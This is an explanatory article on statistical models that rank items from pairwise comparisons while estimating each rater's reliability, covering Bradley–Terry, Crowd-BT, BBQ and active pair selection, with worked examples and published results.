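# Annotator reliability models for pairwise comparisons and preference data

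## Ranking items from comparisons, and why raters complicate it

Annotator reliability models are statistical models that use one set of judgments to estimate both how good each item is and how reliable each rater is. A rater can be a person or an AI system. Here the judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which a rater looks at two items, such as two essays, translations or chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable users of the method. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that many leaderboards for AI models now depend on it too. People generally find choosing between two items easier than scoring one, and their answers are more consistent.

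Suppose three raters compare summaries A, B and C of the same news article, and each rater sees every pair once. Rosa prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Sam gives the same answers as Rosa, and Tove gives the opposite answer every time. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 2 to 1.

Most people would rank the summaries A, B, C without asking why Tove disagreed, and nine judgments are too few to tell. Tove may have misread the instructions and picked the worse summary each time, in which case the answers are good evidence for the order A, B, C once someone flips them. Tove may have clicked at random, in which case the answers are no evidence about the order (random clicks would contradict Rosa on all three pairs one time in eight). Or Tove may like short summaries while Rosa and Sam like long ones, in which case there may not be a single ranking to find.

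### Two models of a noisy choice

To do better than counting votes, an analyst needs to explain why raters sometimes pick the worse item. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone started from the fact that one observer often judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He proposed that each look at an item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. He defined the scale so that the impressions of any one item follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the item's score, s_i.

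The full law allows every item its own spread and allows the two impressions in a comparison to correlate. That is a lot to estimate: five items, with a single correlation for all pairs, give nine unknowns and only ten observed proportions. Thurstone therefore worked through five cases of increasing simplicity. The last, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation, and it is what "the Thurstone model" means in the rest of this subject:

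P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance on the scale into a probability.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Each item has a positive strength p_i, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If p_i = e^(s_i), this becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

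A gap of 0 gives each item an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves have almost the same shape. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, cite evidence that the two models perform very similarly. They chose Bradley–Terry because Thurstone's normal curve requires an integral at every evaluation, and most later work also uses Bradley–Terry.

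### Fitting scores to win counts

Simple win rates are not enough to rank items, because a win rate depends on the opposition. An item that met only weak opponents looks better than it is, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so few projects can afford to have everything meet everything. The Bradley–Terry model handles this by looking for the scores under which the whole set of results is most probable. If W_ij is the number of times item i beat item j, the log-likelihood is

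ℓ(s) = Σ_{i≠j} W_ij · log σ(s_i − s_j)

At the maximum, every item's actual number of wins equals the number that the model predicts for it. In the example A won four of its six comparisons, B three and C two. By symmetry B sits halfway between the others, so with B at 0, A at s and C at −s, only one equation remains:

3σ(s) + 3σ(2s) = 4

The solution is s ≈ 0.468. The fitted probability is 61.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 71.8% for A over C, even though the raters split 2 to 1 on all three pairs. These probabilities differ because the A–C gap has to equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, so the fit is a compromise between the direct evidence on each pair and the indirect evidence from the other two. The fit is also very weak evidence that the summaries differ in quality, since the nine results are only about 1.6 times as probable under these scores as they would be if all three summaries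 were equally good.

The zero point in that calculation was arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and therefore also the probabilities and the likelihood, so the data cannot determine the overall level. Analysts either set one reference item's score to zero or make all the scores sum to zero. Both conventions give the same ranking and the same probabilities, but *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proved that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. A badly chosen reference item, such as one with few comparisons, adds to the uncertainty of all the other scores.

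### When no finite scores fit best

Now suppose Tove had agreed with Rosa and Sam. A would then win all six of its comparisons. Raising A's score always makes those wins more probable, and A has no losses that a higher score would make less probable, so no finite score maximizes the likelihood.

Ford worked out the exact condition in 1957. As Wu and colleagues state it, a unique finite maximum exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. This is equivalent to requiring that the comparison graph, which has a node for each item and an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison, be strongly connected. In a strongly connected graph, a path along the arrows leads from every item to every other. The condition can fail because two groups of items were never compared with each other,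 or because one group won every comparison between them.

Failures of the second kind are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues give an example with four items in which A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and the only results across the two pairs are a win for A over C and a win for B over D. Every item has beaten another, but raising the scores of A and B together and lowering those of C and D always improves the fit. Their remedy is to add an imaginary item that has one win and one loss against every real one. This connects any graph, but it pulls all the scores toward each other, and the analyst must choose how much weight to give the imaginary results.

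In the original example, a finite fit exists only because of Tove's three answers. An analyst who deleted them as errors would have two raters in perfect agreement and could not estimate how far apart the summaries are.

### Majority votes and pooled raters

Many projects reduce the raters' judgments on each pair to a single label before fitting a model. Majority vote, as *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) defines it, counts every rater equally, picks the item that most raters prefer, and breaks ties with a coin flip. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe this as standard practice for the data that train language models. The single label hides a lot of disagreement. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of chatbot answers, the study found substantive disagreement about which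 answer was better on about 39% of the pairs.

What majority vote discards is the margin. Applied to the three summaries, it turns three results of 2 to 1 into three results of 1 to 0, and A is undefeated again, with no finite score. With more raters it can destroy the ranking altogether. Suppose ten raters prefer A to B by 9 to 1, B to C by 6 to 4, and C to A by 6 to 4. The majorities run in a circle. The counts do not: A has 13 wins, C has 10 and B has 7, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A at 0.42, C at 0 and B at −0.42. The fit overrules two narrow majorities on the strength of one lopsided result. (It also predicts 70% for A over B where the raters gave 90%, which is a sign that a single scale describes these ten people rather poorly.)

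Training on majority labels also makes a model overconfident. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, the majority of 101 such raters prefers A about 98% of the time, so a model trained only on majorities learns 98% instead of 60%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between A and B grows from 0.41 to about 3.9, nearly tenfold. This agrees with a theoretical result for linear classifiers with m labels per example. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) found that majority voting inflates the fitted scale by roughly √m. It also found that majority voting makes the estimated direction less precise. With a correct model, the variance of that estimate falls as 1/m when the fit uses every label, but only as 1/√m when it uses majorities.

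The same work also contains an argument for majority vote, however. When the model is wrong, for instance because labelers respond to the same example with different degrees of noise, extra labels per example eventually stop improving the fit that uses them all, while the majority-vote fit keeps improving at its slower rate. Keeping every label is therefore clearly better only if the model describes the raters properly, which the simplest model does not do when raters differ in quality.

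That simplest model pools all raters' judgments into the same counts W_ij, so the likelihood doesn't depend on who made which judgment. Suppose that in a second panel, Rosa answers as before, Sam prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and Tove prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Sam and Tove now each contradict themselves. But the counts are still 2 to 1 on every pair, so the pooled fit is the same as for the first panel, where all three raters were consistent. Pooling assumes that all raters share one set of scores and are equally noisy, and that their judgments are independent given the scores.

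Violating these assumptions can shrink the estimated gaps between items or change their order. Suppose attentive raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, but a third of all judgments are coin flips. The pooled share for A drops to 70%, and the estimated gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.85. If the careless raters are spread evenly over a balanced set of pairs, the order should stay the same. If they handle most of the comparisons involving one item, its score moves toward those of its opponents and the order can change.

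Thurstone saw a version of this problem in 1927. His law of comparative judgment describes one observer who judges each pair many times. Applying it to many observers who each judge every pair once takes an extra assumption, which Thurstone called safe if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the items. A group in which half want long summaries and half want short ones is split in this way, which leaves open what the true preference would be.

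### Estimating the raters along with the answers

The idea of estimating rater quality without an answer key came from work on categorical labels, where each item belongs to one of several classes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true entry. Given the true entries, one could count each observer's mistakes to get their error rates, or use known error rates to work out how probable each entry is, giving more weight to careful observers. Dawid and Skene had neither, so their procedure starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the vote shares, and estimates each observer's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood, and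 they called the algorithm "slow but sure". If most observers share a mistake, however, the procedure will treat them as the accurate ones.

This kind of model improves on raw vote shares but can be overconfident. If three observers are each right 80% of the time and split 2 to 1 on a question with two answers that were equally likely beforehand, the majority answer is 80% likely to be correct, though its vote share is only 67%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports that vote shares were also underconfident across 39 datasets of human labels, while Dawid–Skene and similar models were overconfident. One likely reason for the overconfidence is that the models treat observers as independent when they tend to err on the same items.

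In one respect, comparisons make raters easier to check than categorical labels do, because a single set of item scores ties together the answers about all pairs. With categorical labels, knowing one patient's class doesn't determine the next patient's. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, but their scores have only 99 free parameters. An analyst can therefore check a rater's answer on a pair that nobody else saw by using other raters' comparisons involving those two items.

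The other change makes the problem harder because good raters can now disagree. In the Dawid–Skene model, perfect observers always agree, so disagreement is evidence that somebody made a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two flawless raters who compare A and B at the fitted gap of 0.468 will contradict each other 47% of the time because the summaries are close. At a gap of 3, they would do so about 9% of the time. A rater who received close pairs will therefore look careless next to one who received easy pairs, unless the model estimates the gaps and the raters' reliability together, for instance by giving each rater an accuracy parameter.

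Much of the current interest in these models comes from language model training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons between pairs of its responses and use them to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is the Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood with a network in place of a list of scores. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, uses the same loss, but a response's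 score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. Neither loss has a term for the rater, so both pool the labels from all raters.

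## Crowd-BT: an accuracy parameter for each rater

In 2013 Chen and colleagues published Crowd-BT, a model that keeps a single set of scores for all raters but lets the raters differ in reliability. It adds an accuracy parameter for each rater, η_k, which is the probability that rater k reports the true preference rather than its reverse. A perfect rater has η_k = 1, a spammer who clicks at random has 0.5, and a rater who always gives the opposite of the true answer, whether from malice or misread instructions, has 0.

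### From the true preference to the reported one

The "true preference" in this definition is itself partly random. For each comparison of items i and j, the model supposes that a true preference first comes up in favour of i with the Bradley–Terry probability p = σ(s_i − s_j). Rater k then reports that preference with probability η_k and reverses it otherwise. So rater k can end up choosing i in two ways: the preference favours i and the rater reports it, or the preference favours j and the rater reverses it. Adding the two probabilities gives

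P(k says i beats j) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

Take a pair with p = 0.8. A rater with η = 0.9 chooses i with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With η = 0.5 the probability is 0.50, and with η = 0.1 it is 0.26. The pattern is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

P(k says i beats j) = 1/2 + (2η_k − 1)(p − 1/2)

Crowd-BT multiplies the distance between p and 0.5 by 2η_k − 1. A rater with η_k = 0.9 keeps 80% of that distance, and one with η_k = 0.5 keeps none of it. A rater with η_k = 0.1 also keeps 80%, but favors the weaker item. When two items are equally good, every rater picks either one with probability 0.5. When the items are very unequal, the probability of picking the better one levels off at η_k, so a rater with η_k = 0.9 gets one obvious pair in ten wrong. Even a rater with η_k = 1 picks the weaker item 20% of the time when p = 0.8.

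Answers from a spammer, a rater with η = 0.5, don't affect the fitted scores because they have probability 1/2 whatever the scores are. For a rater with η = 0, the answer "i beats j" has probability 1 − p, which is the probability that a perfect rater would say "j beats i". The fit therefore treats the answer as if it were reversed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with the original scores and one with every score's sign reversed, where η_k is rater k's share of the first.

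Crowd-BT partially discounts answers from raters between these extremes, by an amount that depends on the answer. One can measure an answer's influence on the estimated gap s_i − s_j by how fast its log-probability changes with the gap. When p = 0.8 and a rater picks the weaker item, the answer lowers the estimated gap with an influence of 0.80 if the rater is perfect and 0.49 if η = 0.9. At a gap of 3, where p is about 0.95, these values are 0.95 and 0.26. Crowd-BT therefore discounts an answer most heavily when it contradicts a wide gap, because rater error is then the most likely explanation.

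Estimating η_k is simple when the scores are known. Suppose a rater sides with the stronger item on 7 of 10 pairs that all have p = 0.8. Setting 1/2 + (2η − 1) × 0.3 equal to 0.7 gives η = 0.83. If the pairs were so easy that p was almost 1, the same 7 out of 10 would give η = 0.70. Raters are therefore not marked down for being given close pairs. But the estimates are rough. A rater who sides with the stronger item on 8, 9 or 10 of the ten pairs gets η = 1, the maximum. Even with twenty answers at the same 70% rate, the standard error of η is about 0.17.

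### Fitting scores and accuracies in turn

Nobody knows the scores beforehand, so Crowd-BT estimates both sets of numbers by maximizing

Σ_k Σ_(i,j) log[η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)] + λ Σ_i [log σ(s_0 − s_i) + log σ(s_i − s_0)]

The inner sum on the left runs over the comparisons in which rater k chose i over j. The right-hand term adds comparisons with the imaginary item described earlier, which has score s_0 and weight λ, and whose results come from an imaginary perfect rater. Fixing s_0, say at zero, sets the overall level of the scores, so they don't have to be constrained to sum to zero.

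The fitting procedure alternates between updating the scores and updating the accuracies until the estimates converge. It updates the scores with limited-memory BFGS, a standard gradient method, while holding the accuracies fixed. It then holds the scores fixed and updates each accuracy with Newton's method, keeping it between 0 and 1.

Rosa and Sam both ranked the summaries in the order A, B, C, and Tove gave the opposite answer on every pair. With λ = 1, s_0 = 0 and all three raters starting at η = 1, the first step is an ordinary pooled fit, which puts A 0.37 above B (0.468 without the imaginary item). Rosa and Sam agree with the fitted order on every pair, so their η stays at 1, while Tove's drops to 0. The next step flips Tove's three answers, which makes all nine judgments consistent with that order and widens the gap between A and B to 1.56. Further steps change nothing. Without the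 imaginary item, the gaps between scores would now grow without bound, so Crowd-BT can need regularization even for data that the plain model fits without it.

In the second panel of the earlier example, Rosa was consistent and Sam and Tove each contradicted themselves, but the vote counts and the pooled fit were the same as in the first panel. Crowd-BT distinguishes the two panels. From the same starting values, it leaves Rosa's accuracy at 1, moves Sam's to 0.57 and Tove's to 0.43, both close to random, and estimates an A–B gap of 0.95.

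Neither result is very reliable, because each rater gave only three answers. The model also can't represent differences in taste, so if Tove prefers short summaries, it records that preference as an accuracy of 0.

### The upside-down solution

A second solution fits the first panel equally well. It ranks the summaries C, B, A, with Tove as the perfect rater and Rosa and Sam as the reversed ones. Such a second solution exists for any dataset. Replacing every score s_i by −s_i and every accuracy η_k by 1 − η_k changes p to 1 − p and swaps the two terms of the formula, so the probability of every answer stays the same.

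The imaginary perfect rater does not settle the direction, because it gives each item one win and one loss, which treats high and low scores alike. More comparisons do not settle it either. Choosing between the two solutions requires outside information, such as gold pairs or an assumption that most raters are better than random.

Crowd-BT brings in the assumption through its starting values. The objective has several peaks, and the alternating procedure climbs one near its starting point. If every rater starts at η = 1, the first step is a pooled fit, so the ranking starts out in whatever direction most of the judgments point. Chen and colleagues recommend this start whenever the average rater is better than a spammer, and consider it better than trying many random starts. (Starting everyone at exactly 0.5 with equal scores would be useless, because neither the scores nor the accuracies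 would move.)

They suggest starting each η_k at the share of gold pairs that rater k got right, if bad raters may be in the majority. They add that a project without an expert could build gold pairs from its own data, such as pairs that more than ten raters judged with at least 90% agreement. That seems of little use when bad raters are in the majority, because if most raters reverse their answers, the pairs with near-unanimous agreement are wrong too.

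Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, measured how much the starting values affect the fit. Their model differs from Crowd-BT in that it multiplies score differences by a signed number for each rater, but it has the same upside-down solution. They simulated three reliable raters and one reversed rater 200 times. When all scores started at zero and all raters started equal, the fit found the right direction in every run. When the scores started at large random values, it did so in 36% of runs, because the raters who happened to agree with the random starting order gained trust first. With one reliable and three reversed raters, the fit from the zero start found the wrong direction in every run.

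They then tried every mix of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. The zero start found the right direction about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Random raters made little difference unless the reliable and reversed groups were nearly equal in size. Giving all raters the same starting value therefore amounts to a majority vote on the direction of the whole ranking.

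### Simulated raters

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 100 simulated items with known scores. They drew 400 pairs at random and had 10 of 100 simulated raters label each pair, which gave 4,000 labels. They drew the raters' accuracies from Beta distributions, which cover values from 0 to 1, with different averages. The table gives ranking accuracy, the share of all item pairs that the estimated scores put in the right order.

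| Average rater accuracy | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, every rater starts at 1 | Crowd-BT, start set by five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When average rater accuracy is 0.667, with mostly decent raters and some bad ones, Crowd-BT raises ranking accuracy from 0.800 to 0.869. When average rater accuracy is 0.333, Crowd-BT lowers ranking accuracy from 0.171 to 0.109. Reversing that last ranking would get 89.1% of pairs right, so Crowd-BT recovered the order very well, but in reverse. Five gold pairs per rater are enough to prevent this reversal and give a ranking accuracy of 0.897. Five answers provide very little information about any one rater, but pooled across a hundred raters they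 provide strong evidence of which direction is correct.

The result in the 0.500 row is partly luck. Half of those raters are worse than random, so starting every rater at η = 1 gives Crowd-BT little information about the correct order. In this draw of raters, the pooled ranking happened to favor the correct order slightly (0.542), and Crowd-BT improved on it to reach 0.849. Another draw could just as easily have favored the reverse order.

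These simulations also make a rater's errors easier for Crowd-BT to detect than they would be if raters genuinely disagreed about close pairs. A simulated rater with η = 0.9 reports the true order 90% of the time, however close the items are, so the labels lack the extra noise on close pairs that the Bradley–Terry part of the model assumes.

Another simulation used 4,000 labels in total, with an average rater accuracy of 0.667, and varied how many raters labeled each pair. With one label on each of 4,000 randomly drawn pairs, Crowd-BT reached a ranking accuracy of up to 0.955, against 0.849 for the pooled model. With 20 labels on each of 200 pairs, it reached at most 0.810, against 0.749. The raters' estimated accuracies correlated with their true ones at about 0.95 or better in every arrangement. Using the labels on new pairs therefore improves the ranking and hardly worsens the estimates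 of rater accuracy.

### Real raters

In the 2013 paper's test on real data, raters judged which of two texts was harder to read. The 491 documents had gold-standard difficulty levels from 1 to 12, and 624 people in the United States and Canada made 12,728 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, with a limit of 40 per person. With λ = 1, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit ordered 68.15% of document pairs correctly, compared with 69.78% for Crowd-BT. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting gave 66.88%.

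Crowd-BT beat pooling at all five values of λ between 0.1 and 50, but only by a small margin. Raising λ from 1 to 50 lowers Crowd-BT's score by 2.9 percentage points, which is more than it gains over pooling, and at λ = 50 its lead is only 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues describe these raters as relatively good overall, which limits how much any correction could help. About half of them got an estimated accuracy of 1, but with some 20 answers per rater and a parameter that cannot exceed 1, many raters who were good but not perfect would get that estimate too.

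Later work reproduced the gain on the same task but mostly not elsewhere. Shejole and colleagues reran the comparison on a slightly smaller version of the reading data and got 68.04% for the pooled model and 70.02% for Crowd-BT, the best of eight methods including their own. On about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, Crowd-BT improved the result only from 79.01% to 79.17%. The face dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed gold pairs with large age differences, so there was probably little left to correct.

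In *A General-Purpose Crowdsourcing Computational Quality Control Toolkit for Python*, Ustalov, Pavlichenko and colleagues (2021) found similarly mixed results with a related model that also estimates rater skill and bias. Scores on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list rose from 0.543 to 0.634 on the reading data but fell from 0.885 to 0.870 on a smaller set of face comparisons.

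Crowd-BT also needs a fair number of answers from each rater. Shejole and colleagues simulated 25,000 comparisons of 200 items and increased the number of raters from 500 to 8,000, which cut the average number of answers per rater from 50 to about 3. Every method got worse, but Crowd-BT got worse much faster than the method they proposed.

Raters who always click the left-hand item cause a different problem. If the items are placed on random sides, such a rater is right about half the time. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that Crowd-BT can then only put η near 0.5 and ignore the rater, including any answers the rater did think about. They added simulated left-clickers, each with about 22 answers, to the reading data. Accuracy held steady only for their own method, which explicitly models a preference for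 one side.

### BBQ: the same model with guessing raters

Aczel and colleagues returned to the problem with a method called BBQ, short for Bayesian Bradley–Terry with rater quality. It describes an unreliable rater as someone who sometimes guesses. With probability q_k, rater k judges properly and follows the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise flips a fair coin:

P(k says i beats j) = q_k p + (1 − q_k)/2 = 1/2 + q_k (p − 1/2)

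The guessing model is the rearranged Crowd-BT formula with q_k in place of 2η_k − 1, so the two models are equivalent when q = 2η − 1. A guess is right half the time, so a rater who guesses on 20% of comparisons (q = 0.8) reverses the true preference on 10% of them (η = 0.9). Both descriptions give a probability of 0.74 when p = 0.8, and no amount of comparison data could show which one is correct.

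The two models differ in range because q cannot be negative, which keeps η at or above 0.5 in the guessing model. That model therefore cannot represent a reversed rater like Tove and can only lower q toward 0, ignoring Tove's answers. The restriction also removes the upside-down solution that fits equally well, because reversing the scores would require negative values of q. But the ranking can still come out upside down if most raters reverse their answers, because that ranking then fits better and the few good raters look like guessers.

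The guessing model was not new either. The model of Bugakova and colleagues reduces to it when raters have no bias toward one side. What BBQ adds is prior distributions and a fitting procedure in which every step has a simple formula. Like the Dawid–Skene procedure, it is an expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, but the hidden fact it estimates is whether the rater was judging or guessing. For an answer "i beats j" from rater k, the probability of proper judgment is

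γ = q_k p / (q_k p + (1 − q_k)/2)

With q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, choosing the stronger item gives γ = 0.86 and choosing the weaker one gives 0.62. If the gap were 3, choosing the weaker item would give only 0.27. Each answer then counts as γ of a comparison in the updates of the parameters. For the raters, the update is

q_k ← (G_k + α − 1) / (n_k + α + β − 2)

where G_k is the sum of γ over rater k's answers, n_k is the number of those answers, and α and β describe a Beta prior. With the published settings, α = 10 and β = 2, this becomes (G_k + 9)/(n_k + 10). Every rater in effect starts with ten earlier comparisons, nine of them properly judged. A rater with three answers can't fall below q = 9/13, or 0.69, however bad those answers are.

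For the items, write π_i = e^(s_i) for the strength of item i. Its update is

π_i ← (W_i + a − 1) / (Σ_j N_ij / (π_i + π_j) + b)

Here W_i is the sum of γ over item i's wins, N_ij is the sum of γ over all comparisons between i and j, and a = 5 and b = 0.1 are the parameters of a Gamma prior on the strengths. The prior adds four wins to every item, which keeps the scores finite and so replaces Crowd-BT's imaginary item. With all weights equal to 1 and no prior, this would be a classic method for fitting the plain Bradley–Terry model. The procedure needs no step size, but it can still stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

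### How much BBQ improves the ranking

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that treats all raters alike. Their most informative dataset, IHQ, has 4,074 judgments by 112 people about which of two compressed images looked more like the original. The images came from 28 compression systems. Fifty of the raters had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality, and the other 62 were unscreened. The reference ranking was the official leaderboard of a 2024 image compression competition. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and refitted the models each time to see how stable each method was.

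| Raters | Measure | Equal raters | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | Best system found | 75.30% | 85.46% | 99.34% |
| All 112 | Rank correlation | 0.9205 | 0.9210 | 0.9211 |
| 50 screened | Best system found | 98.89% | 97.24% | 99.86% |
| 50 screened | Rank correlation | 0.9211 | 0.9238 | 0.9204 |
| 62 unscreened | Best system found | 23.59% | 32.44% | 61.42% |
| 62 unscreened | Rank correlation | 0.8371 | 0.8375 | 0.8431 |

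With all raters included, BBQ found the best system in 99.34% of the resamples and Crowd-BT in 85.46%, while the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was nearly the same for both. These results are compatible because 28 systems form 378 pairs, and swapping the top two changes τ by only about 0.005. BBQ seems to have been better at identifying the winner among close top systems, and about as good as Crowd-BT at ranking the rest. The improvement therefore matters a lot for choosing the best system but very little for ranking all of them.

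Screening raters improved results about as much as modelling their reliability. Leaving out the 62 unscreened raters, which removed half of the data, raised the equal-raters model's score from 75.30% to 98.89%. On the screened raters, BBQ had the lowest rank correlation of the three methods, though by a tiny margin.

Part of BBQ's lead over the equal-raters model also depends on the prior. When Aczel and colleagues gave the equal-raters model a much stronger prior that pulls the strengths together (a = 100 instead of 5), it found the best system in 99.5% to 100% of resamples, as BBQ did, although its rank correlation fell from about 0.92 to 0.905. When they kept BBQ's usual prior on the items but forced its raters to be almost equally reliable, BBQ's success rate dropped to about 80%. Estimating rater quality therefore helps at the published settings, but it is not the only way to identify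 the best system. On a smaller dataset of eight image compressors, the stronger prior brought the equal-raters model's success rate to between 70% and 73%, compared with 77% for BBQ.

The comparison with Crowd-BT also needs some caution. The baseline was Google Research code run with its default settings, and Aczel and colleagues describe that code as a simplified version of the 2013 approach. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells ranking and rater-quality evaluation based on Bradley–Terry models and paid for the IHQ study. They disclose their employment and the funding, and the dataset is public.

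BBQ, like Crowd-BT, depends on having many comparisons per rater. The IHQ raters gave about 36 answers each. When Aczel and colleagues cut the number of raters or the number of answers per rater, BBQ's advantage over the equal-raters model shrank until the two performed about the same. This is expected given the prior, because raters with only a few answers all keep a q close to 0.9, and a model in which everyone is equally reliable is a pooled model with a flatter curve. BBQ also did not help when all the raters were careful. On a dataset in which five raters, probably researchers, made more than 3,000 comparisons each, the equal-raters model had the higher rank correlation.

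It is harder to establish whether the estimated qualities describe the raters themselves. In the IHQ data, they correlate with how often a rater agrees with the final ranking (0.55 for screened raters, 0.72 for unscreened), but some correlation is guaranteed because the model computes quality from agreement with that ranking. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems understand emotion, fits a separate reliability for each rater on each emotional dimension, again with a Beta prior. Its documentation describes these as model estimates for a particular task, not independent measures of accuracy. The same caution applies to η and q in general, because without gold pairs they measure agreement with a ranking that the same raters produced.

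## Choosing which rater to ask and which pair to show

Crowd-BT and BBQ take the comparisons as given, but a project that pays for each answer can often choose which two items to show and whom to ask before buying the next one. Chen and colleagues' 2013 paper on Crowd-BT includes a procedure for making these choices. An answer can give information about the items or about the rater, and a pair that is good for one purpose tends to be bad for the other. If two items look equally good so far, an answer helps to separate them but reveals nothing about the rater, since any rater is equally likely to pick either. If one item is clearly better, the answer helps to measure the rater's reliability, much as a gold pair would, but adds almost nothing to the ranking.

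### Crowd-BT's selection rule

The procedure maintains a probability distribution for every unknown quantity. The score of item i has a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance v_i. The accuracy η_k of rater k has a Beta distribution with parameters α_k and β_k, whose mean is α_k / (α_k + β_k). In the simulations, every rater starts at Beta(10, 1), an expected accuracy of 0.91.

In each round, the procedure considers every combination of two items and a rater. It works out how far each possible answer would move its beliefs, and averages over the two answers according to their probabilities:

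G(i, j, k) = E[KL(s_i) + KL(s_j) + w · KL(η_k)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one, which is 0 if the answer changes nothing. The weight w sets how much learning about raters counts, and w = 1 gives the standard expected information gain. The procedure asks the question with the highest G and updates its beliefs. If rater k picks i over j, the new mean for item i is

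μ_i + v_i · [α_k e^(μ_i) / (α_k e^(μ_i) + β_k e^(μ_j)) − e^(μ_i) / (e^(μ_i) + e^(μ_j))]

The first fraction is the probability, given the answer, that the true preference favoured i, and the second is the same probability before the answer. Item j moves down by the same bracket times v_j. Similar formulas update the variances and the Beta parameters, so an update is fast. Choosing the question is slower, because 100 items and 100 raters allow 495,000 questions.

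Raising w can shift the choice from a pair of little-known items to a pair whose order is already well established. For a rater at Beta(10, 1) and two little-known items, both with mean 0 and variance 1, either answer moves the winner up by 0.41 and the loser down by 0.41. The expected gain is 0.18 for the items and 0 for the rater. For a well-established pair (means of 1.5 and −1.5, variances of 0.1), the expected gain is 0.001 for the items and 0.023 for the rater. The little-known pair therefore scores higher at w = 5, by 0.18 to 0.11, but the established pair scores higher at w = 30, by 0.68 to 0.18. The switch comes at a weight of about 8.

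### How much to spend on testing raters

Chen and colleagues simulated weights w of 0, 5 and 30 with raters whose average accuracy was 0.667. At w = 0, the ranking improved quickly and then got worse with more answers, because the procedure sent many pairs to bad raters before testing them enough. At w = 30, the ranking improved slowly because the procedure spent the first few hundred rounds largely on testing raters. A weight of 5 did much better than choosing questions at random.

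The best weight, w, depends on how accurate the raters are. When their average accuracy was 0.667, raising w from 0 to 5 increased the ranking accuracy, averaged over the whole run, from 0.734 to 0.770. When it was 0.909, the same change lowered the ranking accuracy slightly, from 0.841 to 0.837. For projects without gold pairs, the paper recommends, as rules of thumb from experience, a weight of 5 for a small budget and 10 for a large one, or starting high and halving the weight after each quarter of the budget.

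On the reading-difficulty data, the researchers counted how many judgments each strategy needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy.

| Share of best accuracy | w = 0 | w = 5 | w = 20 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

The paper's main claim is that active selection achieves 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the judgments (400 of 12,728). This is less impressive than it sounds, because the best accuracy was 68.4%, so 90% of it is 61.6%, and a random ranking would already get 50%. The 400 judgments therefore achieved about 63% of the possible improvement over chance. Random selection reached that accuracy with 17% of the data, so active selection reduced the number of judgments needed about fivefold. That is still a large reduction, and it was about as large at 98% of the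 best accuracy.

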